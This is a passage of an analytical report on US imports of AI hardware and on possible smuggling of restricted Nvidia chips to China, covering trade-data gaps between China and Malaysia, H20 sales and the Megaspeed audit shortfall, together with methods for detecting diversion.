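Waugh had a language model compare 18,364 ten-digit product codes with descriptions of American industries. The model rated each product's relevance to AI as high, medium or low and gave a reason. It rated 645 products high. Waugh also tried different prompts and a cruder method without a language model, and Horwich reports that the results were similar.

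Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of American imports of these 645 products. Computer hardware made up roughly half of the total. Taiwan supplied the largest share of that hardware in 2024 and 2025, at 38.5 percent, followed by Mexico at 26.4 percent and Malaysia at 6.9 percent. Mexico was the largest source of cooling equipment, at 34.6 percent.

These shares help explain the trade deficit but are a poor basis for counting chips. The 645 products include refined copper, and Mexico's one-quarter share includes wiring and air conditioning. Axios also notes that Waugh did not separate prices from volumes, so some of the growth may reflect higher prices.

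In a news report on Waugh's study, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, Bove (2026) wrongly put AI-related imports in 2025 at $265 billion. Waugh classed 23 percent of American imports as AI-related, which would be nearly $800 billion. The smaller figure is probably how much higher AI imports were than they would have been without the boom. Subtracting the $71 billion that Bove gives for exports leaves $194 billion, exactly the amount that the boom added to the deficit.

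### Who the Taiwanese server makers were buying for

Nvidia estimated that 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The dollar amount is uncertain because the company did not disclose how much of the $42.3 billion it earned from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was data-center revenue. If the share was about 90 percent, as it was for the whole company, data-center revenue from these customers was about $38 billion, with $29 billion for end customers in the United States and Europe and $9 billion for those elsewhere. The actual data-center revenue may be lower, because Taiwan also has large makers of gaming cards.

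The remaining $9 billion would buy about 300,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia gave no breakdown, but some of those chips were presumably for customers in Taiwan, Japan or the Gulf states, and some may have been for Chinese companies, legally or not.

Like Nvidia's 99 percent figure for Singapore, the 76 percent figure is based on where customers are located, not where the servers go. It could include an order from a front company in California if the server maker believed that company was the real user. Nvidia does not explain how it identifies end customers, but it must rely partly on server makers' reports for orders placed through them. Its filing for the quarter to April 2026 does not update the estimate. The figure is good evidence that most of the chips sold to Taiwanese companies were not for use in Taiwan, but it cannot rule out diversion further along the supply chain.

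### Telling assembly from resale

The physical evidence of server assembly in Mexico is strong. Foxconn was building a $900 million plant there for GB200 servers in 2025, and its Taiwanese competitor Pegatron reportedly has five plants in Ciudad Juárez. Parts come in from Asia, and finished servers go to the United States, where data centers clearly need them.

Value added is a less reliable sign. Executives at one Mexican server company told the Atlantic Council's researchers that they had more than 2,000 suppliers, and that the only Mexican ones provided packaging, transport and services. A local contribution of under 5 percent may be no larger than a trader's markup, but it is low because the imported chips are so expensive. Five percent of Mexico's server exports in the first half of 2026 would still be about $4 billion.

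An analyst who expects jobs to grow along with Mexico's server exports might wrongly conclude that the factories are a front. A Chihuahua state official compared the value of one truckload of servers to that of a thousand cars, but automated server plants need far fewer workers. According to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States*, manufacturing in Ciudad Juárez has continued to decline during the server boom.

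Suppose a company with no factory imports 1,000 finished AI servers and exports the same machines at a slightly higher price to a trading firm with no data center. Assembly can't explain why the servers passed through the company, and they have no known user. The company could be an ordinary distributor, but an investigator would have good reason to ask who the final customer was.

Product codes may not distinguish a reseller from an assembler, because server trays and full racks share a code, and Mexico may well import trays and export racks. Comparing import and export quantities is more useful. An assembler that combines 18 trays into one rack should export far fewer units than it imports, and each should be much heavier and more expensive. A reseller would export the same units it imported. This check works best on one company's customs declarations, since national totals mix AI servers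 with ordinary ones.

Malaysia resembles Mexico in some ways. Wiwynn and Super Micro assemble servers there, and the country supplies 6.9 percent of American computer hardware imports, though much of that trade may be in ordinary components. Patel and colleagues add that AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, has some of its AI chips packaged and its servers assembled in Malaysia. They considered these servers suitable for customers outside the United States, since American buyers would have to pay tariffs. Some of the Taiwanese shipments to Malaysia that headlines attributed to Nvidia may therefore have been for AMD machines.

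Mexico sends nearly all its servers to the United States, so an analyst can compare Mexico's export records with US import records. Malaysia keeps many servers for its own data centers and sells others to several countries. Its assembly work is a lawful reason for servers to leave the country, but it doesn't show who buys them. To check where those servers went, an analyst would need import records from each destination, including China.

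## China's and Malaysia's conflicting records of server trade

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz treats the difference as a possible sign of smuggling. This gap is more relevant to diversion than Nvidia's Singapore invoices or Taiwan's exports to Malaysia because, unlike them, it involves a record of goods arriving in China.

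The difference between the two records is consistent with smuggling, but also with several kinds of lawful trade, and a two-year total is not enough to tell them apart. Smuggling would produce this difference if smugglers hid servers from Malaysian customs and then declared them in China.

The gap is $3.2 billion, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. On the scale that Wan Hasan and colleagues used for Malaysia's 2010 gaps, it would be 145 percent, compared with 167 percent for computer parts traded with Vietnam. A gap this large is unusual for a single category of Malaysian trade, but it has occurred before.

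At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared those higher prices, the same sum would buy 40,000 to 53,000 chips. Adding these chips to Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling could count some of them twice, because that estimate relies on indictments and press reports and may already include them.

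### Innocent explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Which figure it raises | Possible size | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-made servers sold through a third country | China's | $0.6 billion if servers follow the 2010 pattern for all goods, but possibly much more | Opposite gaps in China's trade with Singapore and other hubs |
| Shipment through Hong Kong | China's | At most, Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong | Those exports, and Hong Kong's re-exports of Malaysian goods |
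| Free zones | China's, if importers give Malaysia as the origin | Possibly the whole gap | Free-zone records and air cargo documents |
| Different product codes | Either | Possibly the whole gap | Totals for all the computer codes |
| Freight and insurance | China's | About $6 million, at 1 percent of Malaysia's figure | Prices on both declarations for the same shipment |
| Shipping delays | Malaysia's, while trade is growing | Roughly $160 million for a one-month delay | Monthly figures and later revisions |
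| Servers without controlled chips | Neither | Part or all of the $3.8 billion | Number and weight of the servers |

Freight can't explain the gap, because it would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers. Delays are almost as easy to rule out, because they affect only shipments near the beginning and end of the two years, while the gap equals 20 months of trade at China's average of about $160 million of server imports a month from Malaysia. A missing batch of Malaysian data could explain more of the gap, but an analyst could check for that by downloading the figures again.

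### Where the servers were made

If China follows the international recommendation and records imports by country of origin, its $3.8 billion figure covers servers made in Malaysia, including any that arrived through other countries. Malaysia's $0.6 billion figure covers servers whose last known destination was China, which may include some made elsewhere.

Suppose a factory in Johor sells $100 million of ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a bank in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. The gap between China's and Malaysia's records grows by $100 million, although every declaration is correct.

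In 2010, China recorded about twice as much in imports of all goods from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded in exports to China. If the same ratio applied to servers, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would correspond to $1.2 billion in China's records, leaving $2.6 billion unexplained. The ratio is a rough guide at best, because a few companies account for most server production, and one large factory that sold through Singapore could make the gap much wider. In that case, Singapore should have recorded billions of dollars more in server exports to China than China recorded in server imports from Singapore.

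Recording by origin also complicates the smuggling explanation, because a Taiwanese server smuggled through Malaysia is still Taiwanese. If the importer filled in the form correctly, China would record it as an import from Taiwan. Smuggling can therefore explain the gap only if the servers were assembled in Malaysia or importers gave the wrong country of origin. Both are plausible, since Wiwynn and Super Micro have factories in Malaysia, and an importer with false papers from a Malaysian shipper might copy them.

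The comparison may therefore miss much of the smuggling through Malaysia. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said in late November 2026 that a server with restricted chips found in Shanghai had been shipped to Malaysia. If Gigabyte built the server in Taiwan and it was correctly declared in China, it would not appear in any comparison between China and Malaysia. An analyst looking for such servers should also compare China's imports from Taiwan with Taiwan's exports to China.

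### Hong Kong and the airport free zone

Servers that reach mainland China through Hong Kong can widen the gap in the same way as sales through Singapore. This effect can be no larger than Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong. If those exports came to $500 million over the two years, for example, at least $2.7 billion of the gap would have another cause.

*China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, a Council on Foreign Relations post co-written by Peters, compares China's exports with its partners' import records, excluding Hong Kong because re-exports make the comparison unreliable. For nine other partners, including Malaysia, the discrepancies totaled only about $10 billion in 2024, on roughly $640 billion of Chinese exports. This is some reason to trust Chinese customs data in general, but the comparison covers exports of all goods, so it is weak evidence about the data on server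 imports.

Peters also argues that a persistent gap is direct evidence that one side is misreporting. That is too strong for trade through hubs, because both sides can follow the rules and still record different countries.

A route through Hong Kong would explain the gap, but the trade could still be illegal. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a server with restricted chips needs a license to go to either. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller, Runli Tech, that advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in October 2026. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong, then on to Russia or another country. The advertisement does not prove that the servers existed or moved, but if they did, Malaysia could have correctly recorded an export to Hong Kong.

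Free zones are another possible cause of the mismatch. Lawful traders use them to combine and redirect shipments without paying local duties, as the technology news site TNW (2026) points out. Servers that pass through such a zone in transit may never appear in Malaysia's trade statistics. But they should not appear in China's imports from Malaysia either, unless they were made in Malaysia or the importer gave the wrong origin. This weakens lawful transit of Taiwanese servers as an explanation.

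Smugglers also use free trade zones. On June 5, 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $12.9 million) and bound for another Asian country. If they had reached China, they could have added that amount to China's recorded imports without adding anything to Malaysia's recorded server exports.

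### False descriptions and product codes

If the gap arises because Malaysian exporters classify AI boards as parts and Chinese importers classify them as servers, combining the parts and server codes should remove most of it, as it did for Taiwan and the United States. This check of the Malaysian figures should come first because it needs only published data.

In this case, however, even if the gap disappeared, that would not show the trade was legal. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the shipper of the 72 servers had declared them as "computer components." If they had left Malaysia under that label and a Chinese importer had declared them as servers, the two countries' totals for servers and components combined would have matched despite the smuggling.

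In another case of false description, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers in October 2026 that a shipper had declared as "electric components," according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Electrical components generally have codes outside the computer category, so this shipment would still have been missing from Malaysia's computer total.

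A sudden rise in the value per kilogram of Malaysia's parts exports to China and Hong Kong would suggest that exporters were declaring complete servers or AI boards under the code for parts. It would not show whether they had misdeclared the goods or followed a different classification convention.

### Servers without controlled chips

Many servers contain no AI chips, and exporting them to China usually requires no license. Both countries should record this trade, so it does not create a gap by itself. But if Malaysian factories sold ordinary servers to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, those sales could account for much of the $3.2 billion without involving any controlled chips.

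The number of machines would help to settle this. $3.8 billion would buy about 12,000 eight-chip AI servers at $320,000 each, or 380,000 ordinary servers at an assumed $10,000 each. Customs agencies often publish quantities and weights along with values, so Chinese figures for server imports from Malaysia could distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones fairly well. A high average price would still not show which AI chips were inside, which matters because a server with eight H20s was legal to export to China until April 2025.

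A high average price would make most of the innocent explanations less convincing. Some would remain, such as the possibility that Malaysian factories sold H20 servers through Hong Kong.

### Why a smuggler would declare the servers in China

The smuggling explanation assumes that someone hid the servers when they left Malaysia but declared them when they reached China. This could make sense because the US controls bind the seller and exporter, and China does not enforce them. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. An importer who hid the servers from Chinese customs would be breaking Chinese law for no obvious benefit, except perhaps to avoid tax.

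According to WireScreen, the reseller Runli Tech promised Russian customers official import, customs clearance and a complete set of documents for servers with H200 chips, which the United States bars from Russia. These offers follow the same logic, since a buyer who plans to use expensive machines for years may want proper papers in the country where the machines will stay.

Chinese institutions also leave records of such purchases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found government records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers were not entirely open about the purchases, since the chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials.

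Importers may not have declared every chip accurately to Chinese customs. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so importers had a reason to declare H20 servers as something else. Any servers they misdeclared would be missing from the $3.8 billion.

Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips on July 14, 2025. This changed exporters' motives, because an honest declaration would now have alerted the Malaysian authorities. Before then, exporters had less to fear from Malaysian law, though naming China in a declaration could still have helped American investigators.

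Monthly figures would show whether the gap widened after the permit rule. If it did, smuggling would be a more likely explanation, although lawful traders may also have changed their routes to avoid the 30 days' notice. If most of the gap dates from early 2024, the permit rule cannot have caused it. A single total can hide such changes. In Peters's comparison of American and Chinese records, the gap added up to only 1.3 percent from 2018 to 2024, despite a sharp change around 2020. American imports exceeded China's reported exports by about 14 percent on average from 2010 to 2019, but were about 3.5 percent lower from 2020.

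### Legal H20 sales

Anyone who infers smuggling from China's imports must first subtract what Chinese companies could legally buy. The largest legal item is the H20 chip, which China began importing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the legal total at almost $18 billion, more than five times the gap between China's and Malaysia's records.

No one has published how many of those chips traveled in servers from Malaysia. If a tenth did, and the servers went through Hong Kong, the chips alone would account for $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion gap. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, but even a small part of the H20 trade could change the result substantially.

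The subtraction should cover only the chips that Nvidia shipped, not all those that customers ordered. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 27 and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter. An analyst who subtracted all $7.1 billion of first-quarter demand would remove $2.5 billion of chips that never reached China, and might therefore overlook smuggled chips of the same value.

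### The jump in March 2025

Imports of AI-related goods by China and Hong Kong rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, just before the H20 license requirement. These figures, from de Soyres and colleagues, cover the three main trade codes for computers.

| Month | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| February | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| March | 4.7 | 6.1 | 18.7 |
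| April | 4.7 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| May | 4.3 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| June | 4.8 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| July | 4.9 | 10.3 | 9.4 |

Imports normally rise in March because February is short and the Lunar New Year holiday disrupts trade at the start of the year. They rose by about 50 percent from February to March in both 2023 and 2024. The same percentage increase in 2025 would have added $4.4 billion, leaving $5.5 billion of the actual $9.9 billion rise unexplained.

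Chinese companies had good reason to stock up on H20s if they expected new controls, and the timing fits, but the quantity is less convincing. Subtracting the last quarter's $4.6 billion from Epoch AI's total leaves about $13 billion for the earlier period, or about $3.3 billion a quarter if it lasted a year. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to April were only about $1.3 billion above that average. For stockpiling to explain the other $5.5 billion, nearly all of that quarter's H20s would have had to enter China in March, inside servers that cost more than the chips. Server makers could also have finished and shipped machines with chips they had bought months earlier, so Nvidia's quarterly sales don't strictly limit how many H20s could have arrived that month.

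H20s were probably a large part of the jump, but they cannot explain why imports rose again in May, after the license requirement had stopped new shipments. Other hardware must have been arriving in large quantities.

Some of it may have been ordinary computer equipment. Trade under the three codes was growing elsewhere too, and imports by the rest of the world rose by $7.0 billion, or 26 percent, between February and March. Chinese factories also import parts for computers they sell abroad, and may have hurried to buy those parts before American tariffs rose. If parts caused much of the March jump, imports under code 8473.30 should have risen more than imports of servers, and their value per kilogram should not have changed much.

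Double counting of trade through Hong Kong may also have inflated the increase. It is unclear from the published tables whether the combined figure excludes trade between Hong Kong and the mainland. If it doesn't, a $100 million shipment that lands in Hong Kong and then crosses into Shenzhen adds $200 million. If every additional server took that route within the month, the real increase was about $5 billion. That is close to Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales, but if those sales explained the whole increase, there would have been none of the usual rise in March. Separate figures for Hong Kong and the mainland, listed by origin, would show how much was double counted.

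These imports may also have included smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Smuggling worth $300 million a month would be hard to find in a series that rose by $9.9 billion one month and fell by $6.7 billion the next. The Malaysian gap is more useful because that trade is much smaller, so a few billion dollars stands out.

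### Fifty documented shipments and a $3 billion gap

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian trade data. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, and were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, close to the price of one eight-chip server. The gap Juniewicz found is about 240 times the $13.4 million total, though it covers only Malaysia and a shorter period.

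The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. Each case therefore has a known product and route, but the count excludes any shipper who wrote "computer components". C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low. The two shipments that Malaysian customs stopped in June and October 2026 were together worth $25.1 million, nearly twice the total for all 50.

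A mirror comparison can include shipments falsely described in Malaysian records, as long as the Chinese importer declares them as servers from Malaysia. But an analyst cannot identify a chip, a company or an illegal shipment from the two national totals alone. The $13.4 million is therefore better evidence that restricted chips took these routes, while the $3.2 billion is a much less certain indication of how many went through Malaysia.

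Filling the gap would take about 250 shipments the size of the June seizure, or roughly ten a month for two years. Malaysia received enough servers for this to be possible, since Taiwan alone sent it $11.3 billion of computer equipment between January 2024 and April 2025. Finding out whether it happened requires access to the individual declarations. Malaysian officials could check during the review of re-exports that Alhadjri and Zain reported in November 2026. They could use China's monthly import figures to look for cargo of similar weight that left Malaysia shortly before, whatever description and destination the exporter gave, because airlines have to weigh a server even if the shipper declares it as components.

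## Megaspeed and the chips an audit did not find

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI servers, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected its sites in late 2025, it found about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have been in warehouses, at sites Nvidia had not visited, or in China. Unlike the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, this gap concerns one owner, which should know where each of its machines is. Nvidia has since said it identified substantially all of the chips, but it has not published a count.

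### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, a Chinese gaming business with ties to state-backed investors. It took its present name around March 2023, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). It soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia made it an official Cloud Partner. A letter from Senator Cotton's office put its purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales in one year.

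The figure of 136,000 comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Bloomberg used in a December 2025 investigation. According to Thairath Online's summary of that investigation, more than half of the chips were from the Blackwell generation, and the chips were worth at least $4.6 billion in total. That is about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for Nvidia hardware. Unlike the national totals, these records could be linked to one buyer.

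Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports servers and installs them in rented data centers, so the landlords can say whether the machines are there. Epoch AI notes that, according to press reports, Megaspeed bought both directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, a server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Nvidia's invoices would therefore not list everything Megaspeed received.

### Nvidia's count and its later statements

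Nvidia carried out the audit at the US government's request, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia's staff cataloged servers and racks holding the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. That was 37 percent fewer than the recorded imports, a shortfall worth about $1.7 billion at the average price.

Nvidia's public position then changed several times. The table combines accounts from Grunewald, Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

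| Date | Statement by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang |
|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Inventory checks had found everything where it should be |
| December 2025 | Nvidia had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware |
| By October 2026 | Nvidia had identified "substantially" all of the chips |
| By November 2026 | Nvidia had "counted every one" |
| December 2026, under oath | Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge" |

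Nvidia has not disclosed how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. If "substantially all" meant 98 percent, about 2,700 chips worth more than $90 million would still be missing. Huang's phrase allows for no missing chips, but his later testimony was more guarded. He also conceded at the hearing that smugglers had taken some Nvidia chips to China, but did not say whether Megaspeed was involved.

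Stanciuc describes the 50,000 chips differently, saying that Nvidia gave American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 too low. The chips would then be missing from Nvidia's list of sales, and not necessarily from Megaspeed's buildings.

The two descriptions may be compatible. If the inspectors had a list of 86,000 chips and found them all, they could honestly report that everything was in place. That would explain Nvidia's first statement, and it would mean that the inspectors had not initially looked for the other 50,000. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and without its list outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors failed to find those chips or did not know about them.

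### Where the other chips could have been

Some of Megaspeed's chips spent time in storage. American officials found its Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Under the middle assumptions of the capacity test for Malaysia, 50,000 chips need almost 100 MW of data-center power, and a tenant may have to wait months for that much space. Tom's Hardware reports a gap between Megaspeed's declared data-center capacity and the volume of hardware it imported. Buying servers before it had room for them would produce such a gap, but so would reselling them.

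Epoch AI believes the missing chips were mostly Blackwells. These were the newest, so they would probably have been unpacked last. They were also what Chinese buyers on the gray market wanted most.

A rental company loses income while its chips are in storage. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 fully rented chips would earn $2.4 million a day. A company might accept that loss for a few months while a landlord finished a building, but it would be odd to leave so many chips in a warehouse for a year.

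Timing could explain part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes those chips, and Nvidia's inspectors visited before the chips arrived, the gap falls to about 32,500.

The same shipment also came after June 2025, when Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. A server maker may have supplied the chips from existing stock, but Nvidia began shipping the GB300 in quantity only around the middle of 2025, so its partners probably received most of these chips after the ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but at nearly $45,000 per chip, the November imports look more like complete systems. The imports show that new hardware still reached Megaspeed after Nvidia's ban, though they don't show that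 any of it was diverted to China.

The site visits are also in dispute. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The operators may have known the tenant as Speedmatrix or by another name, or the servers may have been moved before Bloomberg asked. Otherwise, Nvidia's list of visits was wrong. If a quarter of the 86,000 chips were supposed to be at those two operators' sites but weren't, the gap would grow to 71,500.

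| Assumption | Chips not accounted for |
|---|---|
| The figures are correct as reported | 50,000 |
| November's GB300s arrived after the audit | about 32,500 |
| A quarter of the located chips were not where Nvidia reported them | 71,500 |
| Nvidia later found 98 percent of all the chips | about 2,700 |

American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Grunewald thinks this is possible but says the evidence for smuggling is thinner than the evidence for rental. Some of the smuggling evidence comes from The Information, which cited people familiar with a related Chinese company. They said that Megaspeed either rented chips to Chinese customers remotely or physically shipped them to China. It is unclear from their account whether any chips were shipped, or how many.

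A Gigabyte server with 72 Blackwell chips, which Gigabyte says it had shipped to Malaysia, reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. This is evidence that a restricted server went from Malaysia to Shanghai, but not that Megaspeed bought it. Gigabyte is not one of the two suppliers Epoch AI names. It would take almost 700 such servers to account for 50,000 chips.

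Megaspeed denies any smuggling. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). But the Malaysian ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and that its visits were routine monitoring, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). The Commerce Department has not cleared the company either.

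### What a sound count needs

An inventory can settle where the chips are if it accounts for every one that Megaspeed received:

Unexplained chips = chips received − documented departures − chips installed − chips in storage

All four numbers have to refer to the same date. The list of chips received should come from Nvidia, the server makers and customs, since each may know of shipments that the others do not. Departures include lawful resales and faulty units that Megaspeed returned. If Nvidia sent replacements, an inspector who counted the new chips as purchases but ignored the returns would wrongly conclude that chips were missing.

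The count also has to cover Megaspeed's affiliates. The Commerce Department named seven related companies in three countries when it blacklisted the group in November 2026. If one affiliate imported a server and another installed it, the server would seem to be missing from the first company's inventory.

Inspectors can use serial numbers to avoid counting the same machine twice. Suppose a company receives 1,000 servers and secretly sells 100. On Monday an inspector counts 600 in a data center. On Wednesday the company trucks 100 of those to its warehouse, which already holds the other 300, and on Friday the inspector counts 400 there. The total is 1,000, so the inspector misses the sale. If the inspector had recorded serial numbers, 100 of them would appear twice.

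Moving servers can also make an honest company look guilty. If it moves 100 servers from the warehouse to the data center after the inspector has visited the data center but before the inspector reaches the warehouse, the inspector misses them at both sites. The chance of either error was high at Megaspeed because Nvidia checked extra warehouses after its first round of visits.

The inspectors should open some of the boxes and switch on some of the servers, because someone can copy a label onto an empty case. They should also record how they convert the number of machines into a number of chips. A GB300 tray, for example, holds four chips that each combine two large pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces separately would double the total.

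Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). That could answer the question if the firm publishes its method and lets investigators compare the chips' serial numbers with the suppliers' records. A total alone would add little, because Megaspeed is paying for the census and Nvidia, which conducted the earlier audit, had sold the company many of the chips.

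A new census also can't show where the servers were in late 2025. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site and gave the space to another company, Zenlayer, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Chips Are Getting Stolen* (2026). Servers may have moved as a result. If they turn up now, someone will still need shipping and warehouse records to show where they were during the audit.

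### Why this gap is stronger evidence than an import surge

The rise in Malaysia's server imports could have come from many companies buying equipment for many buildings. The gap between the chips Megaspeed bought and the chips an audit found is harder to explain that way, because buying more chips should also increase the number it has. A small starting figure, the data center boom and a billing office in another country do not explain why an audit would fail to find installed servers.

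A company-level count can also detect losses that are too small to notice in national data. If all 50,000 chips had left Malaysia, they would have freed only about 7 percent of the country's data-center power, well within the uncertainty of the capacity test. The same chips made up more than a third of Megaspeed's recorded purchases.

But the gap does not show where the chips went. If Nvidia had matched the serial number of a chip that Megaspeed bought to a machine in Shanghai, that would be direct evidence that the chip reached China. A chip that inspectors failed to find in Johor might be in a warehouse a few kilometers away, and even a chip confirmed missing could have been resold to a company in another country.

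In its estimate of total smuggling, Epoch AI treats an indictment as stronger evidence than press investigations. It therefore assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers in a case against Super Micro employees were diverted to China, while its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, almost 40 percent of the computing power in all the allegations Epoch AI lists. If Nvidia did find every chip, the total would fall from about 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. There would still be good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but Megaspeed would no longer be one of the main examples.

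### Who uses the chips and who controls the company

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether Megaspeed complied with the export rules. Alibaba and other Chinese companies rented its servers, which was generally legal until November 2026. Their payments are some evidence that the servers exist, and Megaspeed's rental records could help inspectors check how many chips were running.

Who controls Megaspeed matters more than the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find. If the company's ultimate parent was Chinese, its suppliers needed a license under the 2023 headquarters rule, and the 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find could be a larger violation.

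The evidence on who controls Megaspeed is suggestive but incomplete. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Grunewald cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Holding collateral does not make a lender the owner, but a large customer that is also a major creditor can have a lot of influence. When *New York Times* reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found only two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

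The corporate filings don't make clear who ran Megaspeed. According to Cheong, Alice Huang left the company on November 10, 2023, the day James Tan became a director. Yet American investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Tan signed a company statement in November 2026 as chairman and chief executive. A person can run a company without being on its board, so the filings and the joint statement may both be correct. To find out who controls Megaspeed, investigators will need its shareholder agreements, loan terms and payment records as well as a list of directors.

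### The investigations up to December 2026

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, its agents carried out an inspection with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In their joint statement of November 16, 2026, the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" but did not say that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

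Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the halt followed an intervention by Nvidia's lawyer. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes it to a Justice Department request and adds that no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by November 11. The dispute matters for judging the agencies but isn't evidence about where the chips went.

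On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The department did not say that diversion had occurred. The listing is evidence that several US agencies took the risk seriously, but the agencies did not have to prove a crime or publish an inventory to impose the listing.

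Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own laws. The home affairs ministry said police had found insufficient evidence of offenses by Alice Huang relating to Megaspeed, but the investigation of the company continued. The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reports that Singapore and the United States are also planning a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls. A Singaporean finding of fraud would not necessarily mean that chips had reached China, and the company could still have broken American law even if Singapore decided not to prosecute.

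Malaysia's inquiry addresses the missing chips most directly. Its trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether anyone re-exported the chips that Speedmatrix brought in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Officials can start with the permits for exports since July 2025, but earlier shipments will take longer to trace.

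## Alleged diversion in Singapore and Bangkok, and what trade data showed

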